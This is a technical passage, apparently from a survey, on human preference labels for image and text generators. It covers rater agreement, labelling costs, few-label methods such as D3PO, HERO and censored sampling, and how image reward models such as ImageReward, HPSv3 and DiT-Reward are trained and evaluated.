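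The results of Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that the number of labels mattered more than their reliability, although they conclude that reliable labels make this kind of learning work. When they replaced the human labels with error-free simulated ones for the same translations, BLEU was 28.2 with scores and 27.8 with choices, almost the same as with the human labels. Keeping only the most consistent raters did not help either. With an unlimited supply of simulated scores, BLEU reached 32.5.

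Noise may have done little harm here because the researchers averaged scores over many students. The e-commerce site had only about two ratings per title, from unscreened users, so unreliable ratings could still explain its failure.

Zhao and colleagues found a clearer advantage for comparisons. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all raters produce the same ranking and 0 when their rankings show no overall agreement. It was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores, and it was higher for comparisons in 14 of 15 combinations of painting type and criterion. The experts made 45,900 comparisons and gave 3,750 scores, so part of the gap could have come from the extra judgements, but the advantage remained when the researchers equalised the number of judgements. The advantage tended to be larger for subjective criteria such as artistic conception. This may explain the difference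 from the translation study, since raters can count errors in a translation but have no such standard for a painting's mood.

### Collecting preferences between images

Xu, Liu and colleagues spent two months collecting the labels for *ImageReward* (2023), a reward model for generated images. Raters from an annotation company saw four to nine images per prompt. They first scored each image from 1 to 7 for its match to the prompt, its fidelity (realism and freedom from errors) and its overall quality. Then they ranked the images by dragging them into five slots, with at most two images per slot, which allowed some ties but still required some choices. This produced 136,892 comparisons for 8,878 prompts.

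Prospective raters had to pass a test of agreement with the researchers, and inspectors checked the labels. The instructions also settled conflicts between criteria in advance, usually ranking fidelity and harmlessness above a close match to the prompt, for example. Such rules make raters more consistent, but the recorded preferences then partly reflect the judgement of whoever wrote the instructions.

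Even so, two raters agreed on only 65.3% of pairs, and two of the researchers agreed on 71.2%. By the formula above, 65.3% agreement implies that each rater is right about 78% of the time and that each label carries 0.23 bits of information.

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collects its labels from people who want the pictures, through a web app in which users type their own prompts, see two images and pick one or declare a tie. The app then replaces the rejected image with a new one. The researchers also tried pairs without a tie option and sets of four, but pairs with a tie option gave the best agreement and kept users most engaged. When friends and colleagues of the researchers tried to predict the users' choices, they scored 68.0%, against 56.8% for random guessing (a tie could earn half a point). Like paid raters, they did not know what the user had in mind, which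 a short prompt may not express.

Wu and colleagues report higher agreement, 78.1%, but this may be because their images came from generators of very different quality, which made many of the choices easy. Raters agreed 93.1% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with the much weaker GLIDE, but 65.2% of the time when comparing versions 1.4 and 2.0 of Stable Diffusion. The lower figure is almost the same as for *ImageReward*, whose images all came from Stable Diffusion.

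Labels on easy pairs are more accurate but often less useful, because the outcome was predictable. A developer improving a generator needs to choose between outputs that are close in quality, and those are the pairs on which raters disagree. *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) similarly found that when its three raters all disagreed on a prompt, both generators had often produced relevant images.

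Explicit criteria may help raters agree. In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), raters were told to check objects, colours, counts and positions against the prompt, and to ignore beauty unless the prompt asked for it. Their agreement averaged 0.68 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But even on these factual questions, it ranged from 0.41 to 0.87 between pairs of raters.

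*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025), the latest dataset in the HPS series, used 9 to 19 raters per pair. To qualify, applicants had to match the verdicts of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs. The researchers kept only pairs with near-unanimous agreement (they give the threshold as 90% in one place and 95% in another). The remaining labels contain little noise, but also few of the close decisions that a reward model will later have to make.

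### Text, experts and the price of a label

Agreement on text is similar. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement on 300 pairs of replies and cites 60–75% as the usual range.

Experts also disagree, both with each other and with crowd workers. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) analysed MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of replies. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs, counting a tie as a separate answer. On the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowd workers, the two groups gave different answers 23.6% of the time and named opposite winners 9.2% of the time. These pairs were probably easier than average, so such conflicts may be more common in the full dataset.

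The choice of group did not change the ranking of the six language models in the dataset, because most of the conflicts cancelled out in the averages. For a ranking of ten models, Jha estimates an 86% chance that the choice of group would change the order of at least two. The cancellation may protect a reward model less, because it learns from individual labels, but Jha did not test this. The figures also don't show which group was right. Experts are the natural choice for checking facts, but their tastes in tone or length may differ from those of the people who will use the model.

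Wages explain some of the wide variation in the cost of a label. Wu and colleagues paid their raters 20 yuan an hour, about three dollars, while the raters for *Prompt Refinement with Image Pivot for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) earned 30 dollars an hour. In *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025), raters took about 45 seconds to choose between two texts and about 53 seconds to give a score on a five-point scale, but only five people used each format, so the difference in time means little. Excluding recruitment, testing and inspection, a 45-second judgement costs about 4 cents at the lower wage and 38 cents at the higher one, or 1.13 dollars if three people judge each item.

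### Whose preferences the average represents

Raters can disagree because their tastes differ, though we have so far counted disagreement as error. If one person likes muted colours and another likes bright ones, neither has made a mistake, and better instructions will not make them agree.

Comparison data often cannot show whether raters are inconsistent or disagree with one another. Suppose 60% of labels favour a painterly image over a photographic one. Perhaps everyone slightly prefers the painterly image but chooses inconsistently, or 60% of people always prefer it and 40% always prefer the other. The Bradley–Terry model fits the same score gap, about 0.4, in both cases. A generator that always produces painterly images would suit everyone in the first case but always fail the same 40% of people in the second. To tell the cases apart, a project has to record who gave each label and ask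 the same people repeatedly.

The label format also affects which image wins. Suppose the 60% rate the painterly image 6 out of 7 and the photographic one 5, while the 40% rate them 2 and 7. The painterly image wins most comparisons, but its average score is 4.4, against 5.8 for the photographic one. Comparisons record only which image each rater prefers, so they miss the strength of that preference, which average scores reflect if raters use the scale in the same way.

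Maximising either quantity can leave only the majority's favourite in the outputs. If the generator learns to produce whatever has the highest average rating for each prompt, it may stop producing the minority's favourite altogether, even though 40% of people wanted it. The KL penalty slows this down, but only by keeping the generator close to its original mix of styles, which nobody chose to suit the minority.

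Some projects deliberately favour the majority's preferences. Xu and colleagues list departures from "average or mainstream human preference" in style among the defects of image generators. Ma and colleagues dropped contested pairs, which has a similar effect because pairs that divide people by taste are among the first removed. The "average" also depends on who the raters are. Wu and colleagues used a team of 57 contractors, 37 of them aged between 25 and 35.

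One alternative is to learn a separate reward for each person. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) does this for the 631 *Pick-a-Pic* users with the most comparisons, and sets aside 50 comparisons from each user to test the predictions. The method needs each person's past choices, which a new user does not have.

It also assumes that each person has stable preferences to learn. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that this is often untrue. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion on, then give a different answer months later. People may also choose A over B in a direct comparison but give B the higher score. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from data on harmful prompts, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. If the inconsistency had been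 random noise that cancels out, removing those raters should have changed far fewer verdicts.

A consistency check can miss differences in how raters interpret a question. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be perfectly consistent but will still disagree with one who takes it to mean "supportive". Clearer instructions would fix that disagreement, whereas a real difference of taste calls for separate rewards or a more varied generator. Filtering out inconsistent raters can also remove real preferences along with the noise if some groups answer less consistently because the questions are less familiar to them.

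## Improving a generator directly from a small number of human labels

One way to avoid averaging over people with different tastes is to optimise for one person or one narrow task at a time. No reward model then has to cover every prompt, and one person may be able to supply all the labels in an afternoon. The oldest methods search for the output a person likes best without changing the generator, while newer ones change how the generator behaves.

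### Interactive evolution

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate designs, scores them, and makes the next generation by combining and randomly altering the best. In interactive evolution, a person does the scoring. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001) surveys about 250 papers on the method, with uses ranging from computer graphics to fitting hearing aids. In SBART, a typical art program, a mathematical formula generates each picture. The user picks favourites from 20 pictures, and the program combines and alters their formulas to make the next 20.

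The method copes well with inconsistent users. Takagi cites simulations, based on measured fluctuations in people's ratings, in which the noise did little harm. The search can also succeed by finding any picture that the user cannot tell apart from the best one. The main limit is fatigue. A screen holds only so many pictures, and people usually stop after 10 or 20 generations. Someone who sees 20 pictures per generation therefore judges at most 400, which is very few for an evolutionary search.

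*Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) dealt with fatigue by letting people continue each other's work. Users of the website evolve a picture until they are satisfied and then publish it for anyone else to develop further. Each user follows a separate branch, so the site doesn't have to reconcile conflicting tastes, unlike systems that evolve pictures by popular vote. Users published over 7,000 pictures from more than 140,000 generations, or about 20 generations per picture. Takagi expects no more than that from one person, but a picture at the end of a long chain of branches draws on many people's effort. Most visitors showed little interest in evolving anything, though, and Secretan and colleagues concede that the site can't match expert designers.

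Evolution can also search the inputs of a trained generator. Hall and Yaman (2024), in *Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space*, did this with a network trained to produce art. The network makes each picture from a list of numbers, which is a point in its latent space. Evolving these lists gives a user more control than sampling them at random.

### Preferential Bayesian optimisation

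Simple interactive evolution uses a choice to select parents and then forgets it. *Preferential Bayesian optimisation* keeps every choice and uses all of them to decide what to show next, so it needs fewer questions. Suppose someone is adjusting the brightness and contrast of a photograph and can say only which of two versions looks better. González, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, describe a round of four steps:

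1. The program fits a *Gaussian process* to the choices so far. This model gives a predicted score and a margin of uncertainty for every combination of settings. It assumes that similar settings have similar scores, so each choice also provides information about settings that nobody has seen. A formula like Bradley–Terry's links the hidden scores to the choices.
2. The program computes an *acquisition function*, which estimates how useful each possible question would be.
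3. It shows the user the pair with the highest value.
4. It adds the user's answer to the data and starts again.

When the questions run out, the program reports the settings that the model considers best.

A common acquisition function is the expected improvement:

$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\; f(x) - f^*)\right]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the uncertain score of setting $x$, and $f^*$ is the score of the best setting so far. Suppose the model predicts that one setting is 0.1 better than the current best, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that a second is equal to the best, with a standard deviation of 1. The expected improvement is about 0.11 for the first and 0.40 for the second. The program therefore shows the second, because it could turn out much better than the current best, and if it turns out worse, only one question is wasted.

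González and colleagues found that expected improvement tends to stay too close to settings that already look good. Their alternative draws one random function consistent with the choices so far and takes its best point as the first option. The second option is the opponent whose chance of winning is most uncertain under the model. The result itself can stay unpredictable even after that chance is well known. Two equally good photographs each win half the time, so choosing pairs by unpredictability would keep showing the same pair without gaining any information.

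This rule did best in simulated tests on functions of one or two variables, with 200 comparisons each. A bandit method that treated about 900 candidate points as unrelated options took thousands of comparisons to converge. Nearly all of the reduction in comparisons comes from assuming that neighbouring points have similar scores.

*Sequential Gallery for Interactive Visual Design Optimization* (Koyama, Sato and Goto, 2020) applied the method to a photo editor with 12 colour controls. The user sees a grid of 25 versions instead of a pair, covering a two-dimensional slice of the 12-dimensional space. Clicking the best version zooms in on the area around it, and after four clicks the program picks a new slice through the chosen version. Six people edited two photographs each and were satisfied in 11 of the 12 cases, after an average of 5.4 rounds of about 15 seconds each, or about 80 seconds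 in total. The study did not time the same people using ordinary sliders. The one participant with photo editing experience wanted sliders in addition to the grid. Takagi similarly reports that evolved lighting design helped beginners but not professionals.

The method works for a few dozen settings at most, and Koyama and colleagues put the limit at around 20. A Gaussian process generalises from nearby points, and in a high-dimensional space almost no points are close together. Even if each control's range is divided only into a high half and a low half, 12 controls give 4,096 combinations, 20 give about a million, and the 128 latent dimensions of one 3D shape generator give about $3 \times 10^{38}$. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Menn, Kober and colleagues, 2026) gets further by searching only part of the space at a time, which helped most in high-dimensional problems.

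A generator has far too many weights to tune like sliders. Even the GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues trained had 774 million. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) also notes that the computing time and memory a Gaussian process requires scale poorly with the number of dimensions and observations. Comparing two settings of the weights would also take many judgements, because each setting gives a different picture for every prompt and every random draw, whereas a slider setting gives one picture that a person can judge at a glance.

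### D3PO: comparisons that update the generator

A computer can differentiate the generator's own probabilities, so one human choice between two pictures can provide a gradient that adjusts all the weights at once.

*Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) presents D3PO, which adapts direct preference optimisation to diffusion models. Direct preference optimisation fine-tunes language models on comparisons without a separate reward model. In D3PO, the generator makes several pictures for a prompt from the same starting noise, and a person judges them. Training then makes the denoising steps that led to the preferred picture more probable, relative to a reference model, and those that led to the rejected picture less probable.

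Treating a picture as one long sequence of steps would need over 100 gigabytes of graphics memory, so D3PO updates the model one step at a time. It assumes that every step towards the better picture was also better. This is often false, since a late step can spoil a good layout, but such errors should partly cancel over many comparisons. With 20 steps, each comparison gives 20 training examples, all labelled by the same human judgement.

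Yang and colleagues first tested D3PO on goals that a program can measure, such as image file size. Training only on which of two images scored higher worked nearly as well as methods that used the scores themselves. They then used human labels to reduce malformed hands. In each of five rounds, people sorted 1,000 images generated from the prompt "1 hand" into normal and deformed. Making images safer took ten such rounds. These totals match the 5,000 to 10,000 labels per task that *HERO* (Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues, 2024) attributes to D3PO. After each round, the newly trained model became the reference model for the next.

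### HERO: more from each label

HERO aims to do the same with fewer labels. It starts from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a single prompt, and repeats five steps:

1. The generator makes a batch of 64 images (128 for hands). A person marks the good ones and picks the best, and the rest count as bad.
2. A small network learns an embedding of the images in which good ones lie closer to the best one than bad ones do.
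3. Each image's reward is the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the best image.
4. A policy gradient method for diffusion models updates the generator to make high-reward images more probable.
5. The next batch starts from noise close to the noise that produced the good images, with half of it drawn from around the best image's noise.

The second step uses a *contrastive loss*, which for each pair of a good and a bad image is

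$$\max\left(0,\; d(\text{best}, \text{good}) - d(\text{best}, \text{bad}) + 0.5\right)$$

where $d$ is the distance between two embeddings. The loss is zero once the bad image is further from the best one than the good image is, by a margin of at least 0.5. This turns a yes or no into a graded score, because a good image that resembles the best one gets a higher reward than one that barely passed. Hiranaka and colleagues say that this bypasses the training of a reward model. In practice the embedding is a small reward model, but a disposable one that only has to rank the current batch for one prompt.

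The fifth step works because the starting noise largely determines a picture's layout. If one noise pattern produced a single rose in a vase, a slightly different pattern probably will too.

Training with HERO on 1,152 human labels raised the rate of normal hands from 11.9% to 34.2%. D3PO had reached 33.3% with 5,000 labels, about four times as many. The D3PO figure comes from the earlier paper, where different people judged which hands were normal. HERO needed fewer labels to reach only a modest improvement, since about two thirds of the hands were still malformed.

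The other tasks used 512 labels each. The table shows how often the images met the task's conditions.

| Method | One blue rose in a vase | Black cat inside a box | Narcissus and its reflection | Mountains from a train window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 35% | 42% | 41% | 41% |
| Prompt rewritten by GPT-4 | 48% | 37% | 28% | 94% |
| DreamBooth (fine-tuning on four chosen images) | 48% | 45% | 85% | 92% |
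| Training on PickScore | 71% | 56% | 62% | 38% |
| HERO | 81% | 75% | 91% | 100% |

PickScore is a reward model trained on 584,000 of the *Pick-a-Pic* comparisons, which record people's general preferences. Using it made results on the train-window task slightly worse, presumably because most people prefer a landscape without a window frame in the way. A few hundred labels specific to the task were more useful, but even those were hardly needed, since a better prompt worked nearly as well.

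The results for the rose and the cat had a standard deviation of 12 to 13 percentage points across the three people who trained the models. The same people judged the final images, so other judges might give different scores.

Hiranaka and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which mattered. On the narcissus task, rewarding every good image with 1 and every bad one with 0 gave a success rate of 78%, against 91% for the full method. Using similarity to the average good image instead of the best one gave 82%. Much of the improvement over the original 41% therefore came from fresh labels and reused noise, and the embedding added another 13 points. Drawing all the new noise from around the best image made training on the cat task unstable, and success averaged 71%.

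Some of what the models learned carried over to other prompts. One person had favoured green mountains and another snowy ones, and each person's model still produced the kind they preferred when the prompt changed to a hiker on a hilltop. Another model was trained on one suggestive prompt to avoid nudity, and 87% of its images for 14 other risky prompts were safe, up from 57.5%. These tests also reused the saved noise, so they don't show how much of the effect came from the change in the weights alone. HERO's images were slightly less varied than the original generator's, which is expected because the method rewards similarity to one picture.

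### Steering a frozen generator with a few minutes of labels

If a generator already makes good images most of the time, its weights may not need to change at all. Yoon, Myoung and colleagues (2023), in *Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback*, trained a small classifier to recognise a specific defect and used it to steer a frozen generator. If $p(x)$ is the generator's distribution and $r(x)$ is the probability that image $x$ is acceptable, the aim is to sample from

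$$p_{\text{censored}}(x) \propto p(x)\, r(x)$$

At each denoising step, the program estimates what the finished picture will look like and passes it to the classifier. It then computes how each pixel should change to make the picture more acceptable, and adds a small adjustment in that direction to the generator's step.

| Defect | Labels | Labelling time | Defective before | Defective after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
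| Handwritten 7s with a crossbar | About 100 | Under 2 minutes | 11.9% | 0.4% |
| Watermarks on pictures of churches | 30 defective images, plus acceptable ones | About 3 minutes | 11.4% | 0.8% |
| Human faces in pictures of a fish, the tench | 60 used in training | At most 3 minutes | 68.6% | 1.0% |
| Visibly broken pictures of bedrooms | About 900 | About 15 minutes | 12.6% | 1.4% |
| Stray text in "A photo of a human" | About 600 | At most 5 minutes | 23.7% | 1.2% |

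When defects are rare, most of the labelled images are acceptable ones. Yoon and colleagues therefore trained five classifiers, each on all the defective images and an equal number of randomly chosen acceptable ones. They multiplied the classifiers' outputs, so an image scores well only if all five outputs are high. Watermarks remained in 3.0% of images with one classifier and 1.4% with all five. Repeating the guided steps reduced this to 0.8%.

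For the fish pictures, collecting labels online worked better than collecting them all at once. After a first round of 20 labels, 17.8% of the pictures still contained faces. The researchers then twice labelled 20 pictures from the steered generator and retrained the classifier, which reduced the share to 7.5% and then 2.2%. Training once on 60 pictures from the original generator left faces in 6.8%. The later rounds were more useful because they contained the faces that the classifier had missed.

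Steering also worked better than the simpler approach of generating pictures and discarding those the classifier rejects. With the first-round classifier, discarding threw away nearly three quarters of the output, and about 30% of the fish pictures it kept still had faces, compared with 17.8% for steering. This may be because steering pushes pictures well inside the region the classifier accepts, whereas discarding keeps borderline ones.

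The label counts exclude the labels used for pretraining and evaluation. For the harder tasks, the classifiers started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so it only had to learn one more distinction from the new labels. Measuring the results took far more labels than training the classifiers. Each figure for the churches, for example, came from five trials of 500 images, or 2,500 judgements. The researchers did the labelling themselves, using clear criteria, and checked only by eye whether the remaining pictures were still varied.

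### From one prompt to many

These budgets are small partly because the generators could already do what the labellers wanted. Removing every watermarked church picture drops 11.4% of the distribution, which gives a KL divergence of only 0.12 from the original. Yoon and colleagues do not try to teach the generator anything new or to improve already acceptable images.

The tasks are also narrow. HERO's reward measures similarity to the best picture for one prompt, and similarity to a good blue rose doesn't help in judging a picture of a cat. Training separately on 1,000 prompts with 512 labels each would take 512,000 labels, nearly as many as the comparisons used to train PickScore, which can score pictures for prompts outside its training data. Defects are a partial exception because a defect such as a watermark can be recognised whatever the picture shows. This may be why HERO's training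 against nudity transferred so well.

Yang and colleagues also applied D3PO to an open range of prompts, to make images match their descriptions better, but this took more labels. They used 4,000 prompts in each of ten rounds, with one pair of images per prompt, so 16 people made 40,000 comparisons in total. On 300 test prompts, raters preferred the resulting model's images 55.7% of the time and the original generator's 14.7% of the time, and chose images from two other fine-tuned models for the remainder. Human labels can therefore train a generator directly on varied prompts, but a few hundred labels are not enough.

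Fitting a generator to one person's taste is a narrower problem than improving it across an open range of prompts, but a broader one than fixing a single defect. Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization*, consider someone who wants a picture of the street where they grew up. Prompting gets close, but eventually the person can't put the remaining differences into words, though they can still tell which of several pictures is closer. The method, MultiBO, shows the user a set of pictures and lets them pick one or more. It keeps the generator's weights fixed and varies only a few numbers that distort its internal features for layout, colour and texture, so that the search is small enough for a Gaussian process. A typical budget is 50 questions.

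Thirty volunteers compared the final images with the target, and MultiBO did better than five alternatives, some of which used general reward models. In these tests, the person giving feedback had chosen an actual picture as the target, which is easier to compare against than a memory.

MultiBO uses 50 questions to produce one picture, and each further picture needs new questions. HERO uses ten times as many labels, but it produces a generator whose output continues to reflect some of the preferences of the person who trained it. The evidence for this comes from only two people and one new prompt.

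## Reward models and machine judges that stand in for the human rater

HERO and MultiBO use their labels for one prompt or one picture. A reward model makes labels reusable because it can score outputs for prompts that no rater has seen.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model starts as a pretrained network, the *backbone*, which turns images or text into lists of numbers. The developer adds a small *head* that converts those numbers into a single score, $r(x, y)$, for output $y$ and prompt $x$. The backbone of *ImageReward* is BLIP, an image–text model that does a similar job to CLIP. For text, developers often start the reward model and the generator from the same language model, and *DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to images.

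To learn from a comparison, the model scores both outputs, and training adjusts its weights to lower the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $y_w$ is the output the rater preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. Here $\sigma$ gives the Bradley–Terry probability of the rater's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the preferred output scores 1 point higher, 0.69 if the scores are equal and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. The force pushing the two scores apart is $1 - \sigma$ of the gap, or 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73 in these cases. The model therefore learns most from the pairs it gets wrong, which unfortunately include pairs that the rater got wrong.

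A large network can also memorise which image won instead of learning why. ImageReward overfitted so quickly that its developers froze part of the backbone. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained their model only once on each of about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where people compare pictures from unnamed generators. They also shifted the brightness and colours of each picture slightly to make the model less sensitive to such details.

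Comparisons determine only the gaps between scores, so developers have to choose a scale before using the scores as rewards. Ban and colleagues subtract the average score of the current batch of images and divide by the standard deviation. An image with a reward of 1 scored one standard deviation above the batch average.

Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Z-Reward*, use human scores to set the scale of the model's scores. They argue that the comparison loss can push apart the scores of two pictures that raters consider nearly equal, because the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Their raters score pictures from 1 to 5 in half points, and training penalises any difference between the predicted gap between two pictures and the raters' gap.

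### What pretraining supplies

Human labels contain little information. If each comparison carries 0.23 bits, as the agreement between ImageReward's raters implies, the dataset's 136,892 comparisons contain about 31,000 bits. That is four kilobytes, or a page or two of plain text, far too little to teach a network what hands, cows and shadows look like. A pretrained backbone has already learned this from large collections of images and text, so the labels only have to show which differences people care about.

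The results in *ImageReward* fit this explanation. Without any preference labels, BLIP's own image–text score picked the preferred image in 57.8% of test comparisons. Training on labels for 1,000 prompts, or roughly 15,000 comparisons, raised this to 63.1%, but labels for 8,000 prompts raised it only to 65.1%. With CLIP as the backbone, labels for 8,000 prompts gave 63.0%, about the same as BLIP achieved with labels for 1,000.

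To test what a backbone already contains, Yang, Ma and colleagues froze the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and trained only the head. On test pairs from HPDv3, the dataset behind the reward model HPSv3, the frozen version was 72.3% accurate, compared with 77.6% when they also trained the backbone. Accuracy also depended on which layer the head used, rising from 58.7% at the first layer to 72.0% at the best one, about two thirds of the way through the network.

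This experiment shows that the features are useful, but not that a few labels are enough to exploit them, because the head's training data included HPDv3, which has over a million comparisons. The features were less useful on ImageReward's test pairs, where the frozen version was 57.5% accurate, about the same as plain CLIP similarity.

### Image reward models from 2023 to 2025

The table shows how often four reward models and untrained CLIP picked the image people preferred, as Yang, Ma and colleagues report. The dataset sizes come from Ma and colleagues, who built HPSv3.

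| Reward model | Comparisons in its dataset | Backbone | ImageReward pairs | Pick-a-Pic pairs | HPDv3 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | None | CLIP | 57.1% | 60.8% | 48.6% |
| ImageReward (2023) | 137,000 | BLIP | 65.1% | 61.1% | 58.6% |
| PickScore (2023) | 584,000 | CLIP | 61.6% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| HPSv2 (2023) | 798,000 | CLIP | 65.7% | 63.8% | 65.3% |
| HPSv3 (2025) | 1.17 million | Qwen2-VL | 66.8% | 65.1% | 76.9% |

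Qwen2-VL is a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and writes text. HPSv3 also differs from the earlier models by giving each picture a range of plausible scores instead of a single number, to allow for errors in the labels.

HPSv3 leads by 11 points on its own test pairs partly because they resemble its training data, just as PickScore does best on Pick-a-Pic. On ImageReward's pairs, HPSv3 gained less than 2 points from a dataset more than eight times as large and a much stronger backbone. There may be little left to gain on these pairs, since two of ImageReward's raters agreed only 65.3% of the time. A model can score higher on HPDv3, the source of HPSv3's test pairs, because raters were nearly unanimous on most of its pairs.

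A model that is right about 65% of the time can still be good at comparing generators. When *ImageReward* scored 1,000 pictures from each of six generators, its average scores ranked the generators in the same order as human judges did. CLIP similarity had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the human order. Errors on individual pictures mostly cancel in an average over 1,000 of them, but they don't cancel in the same way during training, because the optimiser favours pictures whose scores are too high.

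### The Arena reward model and the value of more votes

The Arena model is much larger than its predecessors. Its backbone, Qwen3.6-27B, has 27 billion parameters, and its head is a single linear layer. Ban and colleagues trained the model on votes cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on pictures from more than 100 generators, after removing careless voters and poor prompts.

To measure the votes' effect, they saved versions of the reward model at several points in its training and used each to train the image generator FLUX.2-dev. The rest of the reward, which came from checklists, stayed the same. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash then compared each resulting generator with the original on 1,000 prompts. The last column is calculated from the others.

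| Votes used by the reward model | Comparisons won against the original | Gain per 100,000 extra votes |
|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 53.7% | – |
| About 100,000 | 60.7% | 7.8 points |
| About 500,000 | 61.1% | 0.1 points |
| About 5.6 million | 64.2% | 0.06 points |

The return per vote falls steeply. From 100,000 votes onwards, each tenfold increase adds about 2 points on average. At 4 cents each, the low end of the labelling costs estimated earlier, the last 5.1 million votes would cost a developer about 200,000 dollars and add 3 points. Arena gets its votes from people who use its site, so it can collect labels that would be poor value for a project that pays raters.

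The exact shape of the curve is less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the last result runs from 61.7% to 66.6%. If the others are about as wide, the difference between 100,000 and 500,000 votes could easily be noise. Each result also comes from a single training run and uses the best of five checkpoints, chosen on the same prompts.

The test may also exaggerate how badly a small dataset performs. Training used about 1,000 votes per update, so the version with 10,000 votes received only about ten updates. A developer who had only 10,000 votes would use smaller batches and tune the training accordingly.

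The curve might have looked different with another judge. Ban and colleagues also trained the generator with PickScore in place of the Arena model. With Gemini as the judge, the generator trained with the Arena model won 64.2% of comparisons against the original, and the one trained with PickScore won 58.1%. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the PickScore version did better, winning 61.1% to the Arena version's 56.1%, even though the Arena model was trained on nearly ten times as many votes and has a far larger backbone.

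Human votes confirm that the overall training method worked. On Arena's public leaderboard, FLUX.2-dev rose from 1,133 to 1,190 points after the same kind of training. Under the usual Elo formula, this means people would prefer the trained version about 58% of the time. But nobody ran the scaling test itself with human judges.

Text reward models learn from similar numbers of labels, from up to 60,000 choices in the GPT-2 experiments to over a million comparisons for Llama 2. Their accuracy also depends heavily on the test pairs, as *CharacterFlywheel* showed with its weak results on later rounds.

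### Generators as backbones, and written reasoning

DiT-Reward tests whether a network that generates images is also good at judging them. It takes an image in the compressed form that Stable Diffusion uses internally and adds a little noise, because the network was trained on noisy images. It then averages the network's internal features at four depths, and a small head turns them into a score.

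With the same training data as HPSv3, DiT-Reward scored slightly higher on all four test sets, including 77.6% against 76.9% on HPDv3. Backbone size made more difference. A version with a 2.5-billion-parameter backbone reached only 71.5%, compared with 77.6% for the 8-billion-parameter one. When the generator being trained uses the same compressed format as DiT-Reward, scoring an image takes 54 milliseconds, compared with 89 for HPSv3, because the image doesn't have to be converted to pixels and back. For ordinary image files, DiT-Reward is slower than HPSv3, at 154 milliseconds.

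A reward model can also write out its reasoning before it gives a score. This may help it check details one by one, but the writing takes time, and a score that depends on written words doesn't provide a usable gradient with respect to the image. In Z-Reward, a 27-billion-parameter teacher writes an analysis of the image and then assigns a probability to each possible score. A 9-billion-parameter student learns to predict those probabilities without writing anything.

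On an internal test set, the teacher agreed with human preferences 89.6% of the time and the student 88.6%. If that holds elsewhere, written reasoning is useful mainly during training, and developers can leave it out when they score millions of images. *Joint Reward Modeling* (2026) takes the same approach, also because written reasoning requires a lot of compute in large-scale reinforcement learning. But the Z-Reward comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the student learned from a teacher that used it.

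The labels also partly explain the high accuracy. Raters worked from a guide with 15 to 20 example pictures for each score on each criterion, and Jin and colleagues dropped the highest and lowest scores for each test picture. Both steps make the target more consistent than a single person's choice, so 89% here doesn't mean the model is better than one that gets 77% on HPDv3.

### Why accuracy on held-out pairs can mislead

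Reward models with nearly the same accuracy can produce quite different generators. Yang, Ma and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with DiT-Reward and with HPSv3, which differ in accuracy by less than a percentage point. GPT-5 scored the pictures out of 10 at 18 points during training. The average was 7.41 with DiT-Reward and 7.18 with HPSv3, compared with 7.29 for the original generator. Training with HPSv3 tended to produce excessive contrast and saturation, while DiT-Reward led to muted colours, stray faces and pictures that matched the prompt less well.

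Test accuracy measures how many pairs a reward model judges correctly, but training also depends on which pairs it gets wrong. A generator can't do much to exploit random errors, but if the reward model consistently overrates saturated colours, the generator can raise its reward on every prompt by increasing saturation. Few test pairs may differ mainly in saturation, so this bias hardly affects the accuracy. The test pairs also come from existing generators, whereas training gradually changes the outputs the reward model has to judge.

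A reward model may also get most pairs of pictures right by judging attractiveness alone, because the better picture is often both more attractive and more faithful to the prompt. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by having reward models choose the correct one of two captions for the same picture. ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 chose correctly 64–69% of the time and HPSv3 76.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model with no preference training, scored 89.4%.

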